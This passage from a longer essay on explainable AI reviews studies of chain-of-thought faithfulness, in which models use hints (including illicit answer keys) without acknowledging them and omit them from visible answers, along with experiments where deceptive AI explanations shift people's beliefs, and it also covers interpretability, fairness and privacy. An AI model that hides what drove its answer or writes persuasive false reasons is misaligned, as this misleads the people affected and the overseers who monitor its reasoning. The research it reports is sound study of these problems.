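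### Measurements from 2023 to 2026

In the best-known early study, from 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position for new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for it. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on one set of tasks, and the explanations never mentioned the position of the answers.

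In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models by giving them six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39 percent of the time. Young adds that the unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a long chain of thought is not evidence of faithfulness. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

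Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and averaged 69.7 percent over 10,276 influenced answers. A model's size was only weakly related to its rate.

These higher numbers do not show that models became more honest within a year. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test and 39 percent in Anthropic's, and Barez and colleagues cite a third study that puts it at 59 percent. Young's test used more explicit hints and a broader standard for acknowledging them, and the model may have changed. Even on the same answers, Young's two scoring methods gave averages of 69.7 and 82.6 percent. A hospital can't rely on a figure from any of these studies to decide how far to believe a model's reasons, and would have to test the model on its own kind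 of case.

A model's visible answer tends to reveal less than its chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched the two texts separately for words related to the hint. When the hint influenced the answer, only the chain of thought contained such words in 55.4 percent of cases, both texts did in 32.4 percent, and neither did in 11.8 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the hint came up in 93 percent of the chains of thought and in none of the answers.

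| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged relying on it | Hint words in the reasoning but not in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 72.2% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 38.7% |
| An answer key hidden in the question's data | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 56.2% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 62.7% |

For the first column, another AI model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second column relies on keywords, a cruder method because a word such as "consistent" can appear for reasons unrelated to the hint. Still, anyone who reads only the answer will often miss an influence that the chain of thought mentions.

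### Whether a chain of thought explains anything

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to make a model interpretable. They require the stated reasons to be sound, to affect the answer, and to include every relevant factor that affected it. Soundness goes beyond faithfulness, since an accurate report of a bad reason is still faithful. The evidence suggests that chains of thought can also fail the other two requirements. In one kind of case, a model writes that the long side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment. In another, researchers delete the line "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of the square root of 144, and the model still answers 12.

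The proposed cause is that these models process information along many routes at once, and several routes can lead to the same answer. A chain of thought is a single line of text, so at best it describes some of them. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence for this comes from small models. They are more confident that people already trust chains of thought too much. Of 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought, about a quarter presented it as a way to make models interpretable, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

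Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short account of a process as complicated as a model's reasoning must leave things out. On questions that require combining several facts, they found that chains of thought that failed the hint test often passed other tests of faithfulness. For some models, more than half did. They also found that models acknowledged hints far more often when given more room to reason, up to 90 percent of the time.

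Another reply is that on hard problems the model uses the written steps to reach its answer. A person may know from memory that 12 × 12 is 144 but needs paper for a long proof. Models likewise often fail at complex tasks unless they write out intermediate steps, and reading those steps has exposed models that were cheating at a task. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can be part of the computation in such cases, and conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task.

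This makes stated reasoning useful evidence for someone investigating a model, but less reassuring for someone the model has assessed. Suppose a recruiter pastes Dina's job application into a language model and adds, "I'm not convinced by this one." The model recommends rejecting Dina because she has too little experience managing projects. Without the remark, it would have recommended an interview. The remark influences the model's answer as the professor's opinion did in the hint test, but here nobody planted it deliberately and nobody is checking for its effect.

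Zaman and Srivastava could call the model's explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful, since the model may have taken Dina's experience into account. Dina doesn't need a complete account of the computation, but the explanation leaves out the one fact she would object to. That fact would also matter to the employer, which thinks it has a second opinion when the model has repeated the first.

### False reasons that persuade

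People might be able to protect themselves if bad reasons were easy to recognize. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025). They asked 589 Americans to each rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then told participants whether each headline was true, and they could revise their rating. About half of the system's verdicts were wrong. Of the participants, 289 saw only the verdict and 300 also saw an explanation, according to an earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024).

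The researchers produced the explanations by asking GPT-3, an older language model, to complete sentences such as "This is FALSE because...". They called an explanation deceptive if it supported a wrong verdict, even if its facts were accurate. In one of their illustrations, an AI assistant blames vaccine production for the climate crisis and names two processes that manufacturers use, although there is no evidence that either causes significant emissions.

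| | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

Explanations therefore made wrong verdicts more damaging. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison is harder to interpret because deceptive explanations had more room to change ratings if most first guesses were roughly right. For example, someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. Danry and colleagues also did not plan this comparison in advance. The effect of adding an explanation does not depend on this comparison.

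Higher scores on a test of careful thinking did not reliably protect participants from deceptive explanations. Participants who said they knew more about a topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after deceptive explanations that would not have supported the verdict even if true than after logically valid ones.

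Danry and colleagues selected explanations for quality, so the average chatbot answer may persuade less than those in the experiment, although current models write much better than GPT-3. The earlier version also included trivia questions. In one of its examples, the supposedly honest explanation is that an aircraft's black box is painted black, and the supposedly deceptive one is that it is bright orange. Flight recorders are in fact orange. The published results concern only headlines, but the mistake shows how easily a fluent explanation can get past people who are checking for errors.

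These explanations were false about the world, but Dina's was false about why the model rejected her, which is harder for her to notice. A reader can look up a headline, or find a logical flaw by reading the argument. But the claim that Dina has little experience of managing projects may be true and relevant, so nothing in the text would make her suspicious.

### Lies, errors and who answers for them

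A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. Whether a language model has beliefs or intentions is disputed, so evidence about its behaviour can only make the word "lie" more or less appropriate.

The strongest evidence of concealment is that models often mention a hint in their reasoning but leave it out of the answer. Brevity does not fully explain this, because models were much more likely to mention the professor in their answers than a stolen answer key. Young suggests that the omission is a side effect of training rather than deliberate deception. If developers reward only correct final answers, a model may learn to keep suspicious-looking information in its reasoning, where it is useful, but omit it from the visible text. Young did not test this hypothesis.

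Some models also give a different account of their reasoning when someone asks directly. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that models that rarely mentioned a hint unprompted usually admitted noticing it when questioned, though it also describes earlier cases of reasoning models denying that there was any hint while using one. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), models reviewed their own worked answers in a fresh conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified an illogical step in all 13 answers that people had confirmed to contain one, but it also wrongly flagged 40 of the other 56. The paper infers that the strongest models are aware of their errors, but Claude may simply have tended to find fault.

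Other evidence does not fit the idea that the model is lying. In a study of logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time, the reverse of what someone covering up would do. "Error" is not quite right either, since the omissions follow patterns and are not random. It seems most accurate to say that the model has learned to write reasons that look good, and that whether they were its actual reasons had too little influence on what it learned.

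The people who pass these reasons on can lie. If the recruiter puts the model's explanation into a letter, the company is telling Dina why it rejected her. The letter is a lie, whoever drafted it, if the recruiter knows that the remark decided the matter, and a mistake if the recruiter believes the explanation. Most often, the recruiter will not know whether the explanation is true and will not have checked. That may have been excusable when these tools were new, but researchers have since repeatedly found such reasons to be unreliable, so it is negligent to state them as fact to someone who will plan around them.

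The employer is therefore responsible to Dina for the letter, because it chose the tool and speaks in its own name. A clinic has the same responsibility when it forwards a chatbot's account of why a patient does not need a scan. The developer is responsible for how it presents the product. If it labels a text "the model's reasoning", it invites customers to read the text as a record of how the model reached its answer, and it should warn them if its own tests show that this is often untrue.

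Either could avoid the problem by explaining its own decision instead of explaining the model, as Buijsman proposes, provided that the recruiter or doctor made her judgement without seeing the model's text.

### Sound reasons that played no part

Barez and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation can be valuable even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. A medical model might reach a diagnosis by matching a case to similar ones in its training data and then justify it from textbook knowledge. Suppose it diagnoses shingles and points out that the patient's rash forms a band on one side of his body. His doctor can look at the rash, agree that it supports the diagnosis, and treat him. The patient has lost nothing, since he wanted to know what was wrong with him and now has good grounds for believing the answer.

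The doctor could still wrongly conclude that the model uses the location of a rash, and she may then trust it with her next patient, whose rash she has described only briefly. An unfaithful explanation can support a conclusion that she checks, but it is a poor guide to what the model will do in cases where she relies on it alone.

Even the first benefit is doubtful for Dina. Lack of experience justifies rejecting her only if the employer would treat other applicants with the same gap the same way, and neither she nor the model has the information to check that. Amsterdam could have sent Noor an equally respectable letter about her bank balance without revealing why it picked her. Like Ana, whose bank blamed her job changes, Dina might spend a year or more fixing something that had not decided her case.

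A sound justification that had no effect on the decision can thus be enough for someone who wants to know whether a conclusion is right and can have it checked. It is not enough for someone who wants to know how an institution treated her. Job applicants usually want to know this, as does a patient who suspects that a clinic refused him treatment because of its cost.

### Comparison with human rationalization

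People also give false reasons without knowing it. Barez and colleagues cite the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who showed in 1977 that people often explain their choices plausibly but wrongly. In patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated, the half that controls language invented explanations for actions the other half had started. Defenders of COMPAS could point out that judges rationalize too. The recruiter herself might sincerely say that experience was the issue when she had really disliked Dina's accent.

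So an unfaithful reason from a model is not a new kind of wrong, and a company that replaced the model with an unaided recruiter might not give Dina a truer account. But the recruiter's colleagues can hold her to the reason she gives. If she says the job needs three years' experience and then interviews someone with only one year, they can ask her why. The reason a model gives about Dina does not constrain how it assesses the next applicant, unless the employer turns that reason into a rule and enforces it.

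The model is easier to test than the recruiter. Anyone with access to it can run the same application with and without the recruiter's comment, but nobody can make the recruiter forget Dina's accent and judge her again. Suppose the model rejects Dina in 18 of 20 runs with the comment and in 7 of 20 without it. The employer then has strong evidence that the comment mattered, even if the model's explanation leaves it out. Such checks are cheap. Young paid $48.99 to have an AI model judge more than 10,000 chains of thought.

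An employer that can rerun the model for a few cents to find out whether a suspected influence changed the result has less excuse for passing on a false reason than a person who can't examine her own mind. This weakens the argument that expecting more of machines than of people is a double standard. Rerunning the model will not reveal an influence that nobody thought to test, so Dina would need to see what the employer typed in alongside her application.

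### Whether the opacity is shrinking

A more direct way to check a stated reason is to look inside the model, as the researchers did with 36 + 59. This has been difficult because a neural network's units, called neurons, often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons when they have more concepts than neurons, an idea called superposition. To study a network, they first trained a second model to separate these concepts.

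In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this was largely a misreading. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, and had earlier accepted superposition. He now argues that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary design improvements that left the model's size and training data unchanged. He says researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, though he presents this as a working hypothesis.

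Other work supports parts of it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that researchers could trace a language model's behaviour through as few neurons as units of a separate untangling model. In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output rather than only what activates them. One neuron that responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel adds the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, which explains a pairing that otherwise looks arbitrary. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons mostly stood for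 related concepts.

Critics doubt how much this achieves. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how a leading model works. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because someone can know what nearly every part of a model does without knowing why the model gave a particular answer.

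The number of parts is also a problem. Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, meaning that few of them matter at any one moment. inneratom-ai (2026) checked this in 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep predictions nearly unchanged fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it needed about twenty times as many as the smallest for each word or piece of a word.

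An account that describes thousands of neurons would be useless to Dina as an explanation, but it could help an expert check whether the explanation she received was true, for example by testing whether the recruiter's remark had affected the recommendation. The expert would need access to the model's internals, which companies often keep secret, so better science alone would not give applicants or patients this protection.

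The reasoning that models write out may be becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A model that can reach a diagnosis without written steps can still produce them when a patient asks, and they may seem just as plausible.

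## How research on explainable AI treats ethics

Papers on explainable AI often begin with an ethical claim, such as that opaque systems threaten fairness and that a new explanation method will help. *Mapping the landscape of ethical considerations in explainable AI research* (Nannini, Marchiori Manerba and Beretta, 2024) investigates how much ethical analysis such papers contain.

### A review of 410 papers

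The research team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for papers that combined terms such as "explainable AI" with terms such as "ethics", and found 410. They removed duplicates, papers not in English, papers from before 2016 and work that had not been peer reviewed. Two reviewers judged each paper's relevance from its title and abstract, and consulted a third when they disagreed. This left 237 papers to read in full. Of these, 143 dealt with explainable AI or ethics without focusing on the connection between them, and 17 were surveys. The team graded the other 77 by how deeply they discussed ethics, whether they used an ethical theory and how central ethics was to the paper.

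| Grade | What the paper does with ethics | Papers | Share of the 77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mentions it in passing | 29 | 37.7% |
| B | Discusses principles such as fairness without thorough analysis | 21 | 27.3% |
| C | Analyses ethical questions but does not link them to the design of a tool | 12 | 15.6% |
| D | Proposes a tool informed by ethics but argues only partly for the connection | 9 | 11.7% |
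| E | Makes ethical analysis part of designing and evaluating explanations | 6 | 7.8% |

Nearly two-thirds of the papers got an A or a B, the two lowest grades. The review lists only 19 papers that refer more or less explicitly to any of the three main ethical theories: consequentialism, which judges acts by their results; deontology, which judges them by duties; and virtue ethics, which starts from good character. A few others use different frameworks, such as the four principles of bioethics.

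These figures may make the field look slightly worse than it is. The reviewers could give borderline papers the lower grade, and their search may have missed work that uses labels such as "responsible AI". A low grade also does not mean the research is unethical. A computer scientist who tests whether explanations mislead loan applicants is doing ethically useful work even if she never mentions moral philosophy.

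The choice of ethical theory can change which explanations count as good. A consequentialist might approve of a persuasive explanation that misrepresents how a model reached its output if it leads doctors to accept more correct diagnoses, while a deontologist who believes in a duty not to deceive would reject it. If a paper says only that its method "supports ethical AI", readers can't tell which standard the method is supposed to meet.

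In *The Role of Explainable AI in the Research Field of AI Ethics*, Vainio-Pekka, Agbese and colleagues (2023) examined what part explainable AI played in 142 studies of AI ethics, concentrating on empirical work rather than philosophy. They note that transparency is the most frequent demand in the AI ethics literature, but that AI ethics and explainable AI share no common framework. They also describe transparency as a "pro-ethical" condition, meaning that it can help people act ethically but is not itself an ethical principle. If so, to establish a method's ethical value, researchers have to show both that it makes a model more transparent and that someone can do something worthwhile with the information.

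### Whose understanding researchers study

Researchers test whether people understand AI systems' explanations, but mostly with participants from a few rich countries. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 206 such studies published between January 2012 and July 2022. In 99 of them, the researchers did not report where participants came from. In 87 of the other 107 (81 percent), all participants came from countries that psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), which have about 12 percent of the world's population.

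Even so, 75 of the 107 studies drew conclusions about "users" or "people" in general, and 63 of those 75 had tested only WEIRD participants. In 193 of the 206 studies, the authors showed no awareness that culture might affect their results. Peters and Carman also examined 34 literature reviews of this research, 32 of which did not comment on the sampling.

Culture could matter because people in different cultures explain behaviour differently. In psychological studies, participants in the United States tended to attribute a person's actions to beliefs or character. Participants in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China more often pointed to social norms or circumstances, such as the economic hardship that led a man to rob a bank. Most explanation methods resemble the American pattern because they cite factors inside the model, and 183 of the 206 studies tested explanations of this kind. One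 learning app showed students the message "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise". Peters and Carman suggest saying instead that the exercise had suited most users at the same level.

They acknowledge that nobody had tested whether people from different cultures respond differently to these two versions, so their review shows a gap in the evidence, not that current explanations fail outside the West. They counted a study as overgeneralizing if it contained even one broad claim, so 75 is a high estimate.

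Later and better experiments have the same gap. The clinicians in Jabbour's study worked in the United States, Danry's participants were American, and the participants who imagined losing in court were British. A hospital in Seoul could not assume that heatmaps or written reasons would affect its doctors in the same way.

### Who gets accurate explanations

Explanations can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this by comparing fidelity, the match between explanation and model, across groups. One of their measures is

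fidelity gap = average fidelity for everyone − fidelity for the worst-served group.

Suppose a bank's explanations match its model's decisions for 768 of 800 urban applicants and 152 of 200 rural applicants. Average fidelity is 92 percent, but fidelity for rural applicants is 76 percent, which is 16 points lower. The bank could truthfully advertise the 92 percent while almost a quarter of rural applicants received explanations that did not match the model's decision.

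The largest gap was 21.4 points, between racial groups, when LIME explained a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. For neural networks that predicted reoffending or deaths in intensive care, LIME's gap was less than one point, so the problem depends heavily on the data.

The group that gets the least faithful explanations can be the majority. When LIME explained predictions of people's incomes, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, but the sex with lower fidelity was only 6.9 points below the average. With a gap that large, it could be that close to the average only if it made up most of the people.

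SHAP showed no gap in accuracy between groups when it used all the features, but gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer. Designers often shorten explanations to make them easier to read, which can make them less accurate for some groups than for others. Training the explanation method differently, or making the underlying model fairer, reduced some gaps without removing them all.

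Equal fidelity does not rule out fairwashing, though, as the bank's misleading rule list showed. This is because the direction of the errors hides the gap, as a theorem from Balagopalan and colleagues shows. The list wrongly approved 6 percent of the women and wrongly refused 6 percent of the men, which together concealed a gap of 12 percentage points. An auditor therefore has to check whom the errors favour as well as how many there are.

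Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, looked for similar differences in explanations of language models. Some of their tests used pairs of sentences that were identical except for words such as "he" and "she". Across 5,040 combinations of data, model, method, measure and run, 72.4 percent showed a statistically significant difference between the sexes, and 54.8 percent a considerable one. Differences remained common when the researchers trained models from scratch on perfectly balanced sentences, so biased data cannot be the whole cause. In these models, the explanations tended to favour sentences about women on three of the measures. However, the models in the study were small and old, and in two of the four datasets the task was to identify gender itself.

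Unfairness can also arise when a company uses a language model to turn SHAP's numbers into a readable letter. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five language models write such explanations for 400 cases in which a model's prediction led to an unfavourable decision about credit, work or education. They told the language model a protected characteristic of the person, such as sex or age, withheld it, or gave a false one. Comparing the true and false versions for the same person shows how the characteristic itself affects the explanation.

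They found two problems. First, the language models made plausible but false statements about certain facts that were more common in some groups. If a model often misdescribes part-time incomes, for example, and more women work part time, women will get more false explanations even if nobody mentions their sex. Second, when the language models were given the characteristic, such as sex, they explained less to some groups or described them more negatively, typically groups that have faced discrimination or negative stereotypes. A more faithful language model removed the first problem, and withholding the characteristic mostly removed the second, but neither measure was enough alone. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that explanation quality varies between demographic groups, although it uses only a rough proxy for faithfulness.

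A bank could therefore pass an audit of its decisions and its SHAP values and still treat applicants unequally in its letters.

The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* proposes a general requirement that people who are alike in every relevant respect should get the same explanation, whatever group they belong to. In its example, a model approves loans for a man and a woman who differ only in gender. Her explanation puts more weight on her debts, while his gives more credit for his income, so they learn different things about what the bank values even though both were approved.

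The requirement can conflict with faithfulness. If the model penalizes one applicant's debts more heavily, identical explanations would hide the discrimination. The bank has to correct the model before it can honestly give both applicants the same explanation.

### What developers see and what patients are told

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* that developers usually have access to a model's internals, while the people it affects often get "vague rationales". They base this on earlier literature and do not measure it, but their classification of explanation methods is consistent with it. They consider four of the six families of methods suitable for developers and only one, counterfactuals, suitable for the people affected by the decisions.

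Dhar and colleagues give the example of a hospital model that predicts whether patients with heart failure will be readmitted within 30 days. The doctor gets a bar chart of SHAP values because she has to act on the prediction, but the patient gets no explanation. They point out that even a sensible design process can leave the patient out in this way.

Giving people different amounts of detail isn't necessarily unfair. The patient couldn't use a map of a neural network. But suppose the chart shows that three earlier hospital stays raised her score. If she saw it, she could explain that two of them were for a broken leg. For more technical problems, she would need an expert to examine the model on her behalf, and the inequality is much harder to defend if only the developer's experts can examine it.

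### What explanations reveal about other people

An explanation given to one person can expose someone else, because models learn from other people's records. The risk is most obvious when explanations use real cases. If a bank tells Ana that it approved an application from a 43-year-old nurse in her village who earns 31,000 euros, she may know who that is.

Averages can also reveal too much. Suppose Ana and one neighbour are the only applicants from their village. She learns from an explanation that the model's average predicted chance of repayment for the village is 50 percent, and that her own is 20 percent. She can then work out that her neighbour's is 80 percent.

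Merely revealing that someone's record was in the training data can be harmful. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a man's record was used also learns that he has HIV. Models can behave slightly differently on records they were trained on, and detailed explanations can help an attacker detect this difference.

Nannini and colleagues list privacy among the values that can conflict with transparency. The conflict is difficult in medicine because explanations that use similar cases are among those researchers have linked to better decisions. To protect privacy, a hospital could show doctors invented cases instead of real ones, limit the number of questions people may ask, and withhold averages for small groups. Withholding those averages would give members of small groups less information, and some of them may already get less accurate explanations.

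### Robbins's case against explainable AI

The philosopher Scott Robbins doubts that better explanations would solve the ethical problem. He argued in 2019 that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on whether AI makes it. A refused loan, for example, calls for an explanation whether a person or an AI made the decision.

An explanation of the refusal is useful only if someone can judge whether the reasons are acceptable. To judge them, the bank must already know which considerations are acceptable. But then, according to Robbins, the bank could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make decisions that require explanations.

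Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, also objects to post-hoc methods, because nobody can check whether their explanations are accurate. People use machine learning to find patterns that they can't describe themselves, so any explanation has to translate those patterns into human terms. Judging the translation requires understanding the original, just as someone has to know some German to tell whether a German sentence means "have a nice day". An employer who uses a post-hoc method to explain a hiring decision therefore adds a second opaque process to the first. Robbins compares this to asking an outside committee to guess why the real committee chose someone, without the two ever talking.

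### Outputs that someone can check

The argument depends on whether people can check an output without knowing how the system produced it. They can look at a photograph to check that it shows a cat, and a biopsy can show whether a mole is cancerous. In chess, a win can show that a strange move was good.

A computer-checked mathematical proof is an even clearer example. If a reliable program confirms that every step follows from the previous ones, the theorem is proved, however the AI found the proof. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, but this doesn't require an explanation of the AI.

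Nobody can check in this way whether an AI has chosen the "best candidate" for a job. Even if the person it chose does well, someone else might have done better, and reasonable employers disagree about what makes a good candidate. Employers need to evaluate the considerations behind the choice.

Robbins concludes that post-hoc explanations have no ethical value. People can tell whether an explanation is true only if they can check the output, and in that case they don't need the explanation. He grants that explanations can be useful for research. For example, a model might draw attention to an unfamiliar feature of cancerous moles, which scientists could then investigate.

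This is a powerful argument, but its first half does not account for the fact that people often check only one kind of output. Suppose 20 of 1,000 moles are cancerous, and a program flags 60 moles, including 17 of the cancers. Biopsies will expose the 43 false alarms, but if nobody biopsies the other 940 moles, three patients will go home with undetected cancer. Banks have the same problem, because they learn whether borrowers repay but not whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. An explanation might not help the people whose results go unchecked, but being able to check other people's results does not make it unnecessary.

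Robbins's 2019 argument is weaker, because an institution can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much weight each should have. Amsterdam chose the inputs for its welfare model and used machine learning only to determine how they affected the score, in a form people could read. Experts can also recognize a bad reason they had not thought to rule out, as doctors did when they saw that a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Robbins presents a choice between opaque machine learning and hand-written rules, which leaves out interpretable models that learn from data.

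The translation argument is right that nobody can fully verify a post-hoc explanation, but people can test parts of it. Someone who speaks no German could test whether a phrase means "turn left" by saying it to several German taxi drivers. Similarly, an employer can test whether a gap in employment led to an applicant's rejection by rerunning the model without the gap, although this would not show that everything else the model used was acceptable. Robbins rightly points out that a model may combine innocent-looking features into a substitute for race that nobody recognizes. The employer therefore can't treat an explanation as proof that the model is fair, but can still use it to find faults.

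Christian Herzog defended explainable AI in medicine in 2022. As Nannini and colleagues summarize the argument, Herzog builds on the principle of explicability and holds that explanations have value both ethically and as a source of knowledge. The two are hard to separate in medicine. An explanation that leads researchers to a new sign of skin cancer may help later patients live longer. Accountability, which is part of the principle, also requires knowing why a diagnostic program was wrong about a mole, and a biopsy can show only that it was wrong.

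Robbins could reply that this shows explanations are useful, not that it is wrong to treat the current patient without one. That would be a fair objection to a general duty to explain, but it does not support the stronger claim that explanations have no ethical value.

### What to measure instead of trust

Researchers often ask participants whether they trust an AI system or are satisfied with its explanation, but the answers are a poor guide to whether the explanation helped. Narayanan and Tan, whose work Nannini and colleagues discuss, argue that people must deliberate to engage with an explanation, whereas trust involves not questioning. Dhar and colleagues add that people often believe they understand an explanation when they understand it only partly.

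One alternative is to measure an explanation's ability to reveal unethical decisions, which John-Mathews calls "denunciatory power". Researchers could build a model that penalizes women and show its explanations to 100 people, then show another 100 people explanations of the same model without the penalty. If 60 people in the first group object and 15 in the second, the explanations help people recognize discrimination. If 60 object in the first group and 55 in the second, the explanations have mostly made people suspicious.

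Researchers could also test what people can do with an explanation, for example by asking them to predict how the model would treat a slightly different applicant. They should report the results separately for each group, especially the one that does worst. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, no existing measure shows whether all groups can understand explanations and act on them equally well. To test privacy, researchers could have someone try to use the explanations to identify people in the training data, and count how often the attempts succeed.

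A bank could test its explanation letters by putting a wrong figure in some volunteers' files and counting how many of them find the error after reading the letter. Ana, whose debts a clerk had overstated, would not have found the error, even if she thought the advice to earn 3,000 more was helpful.
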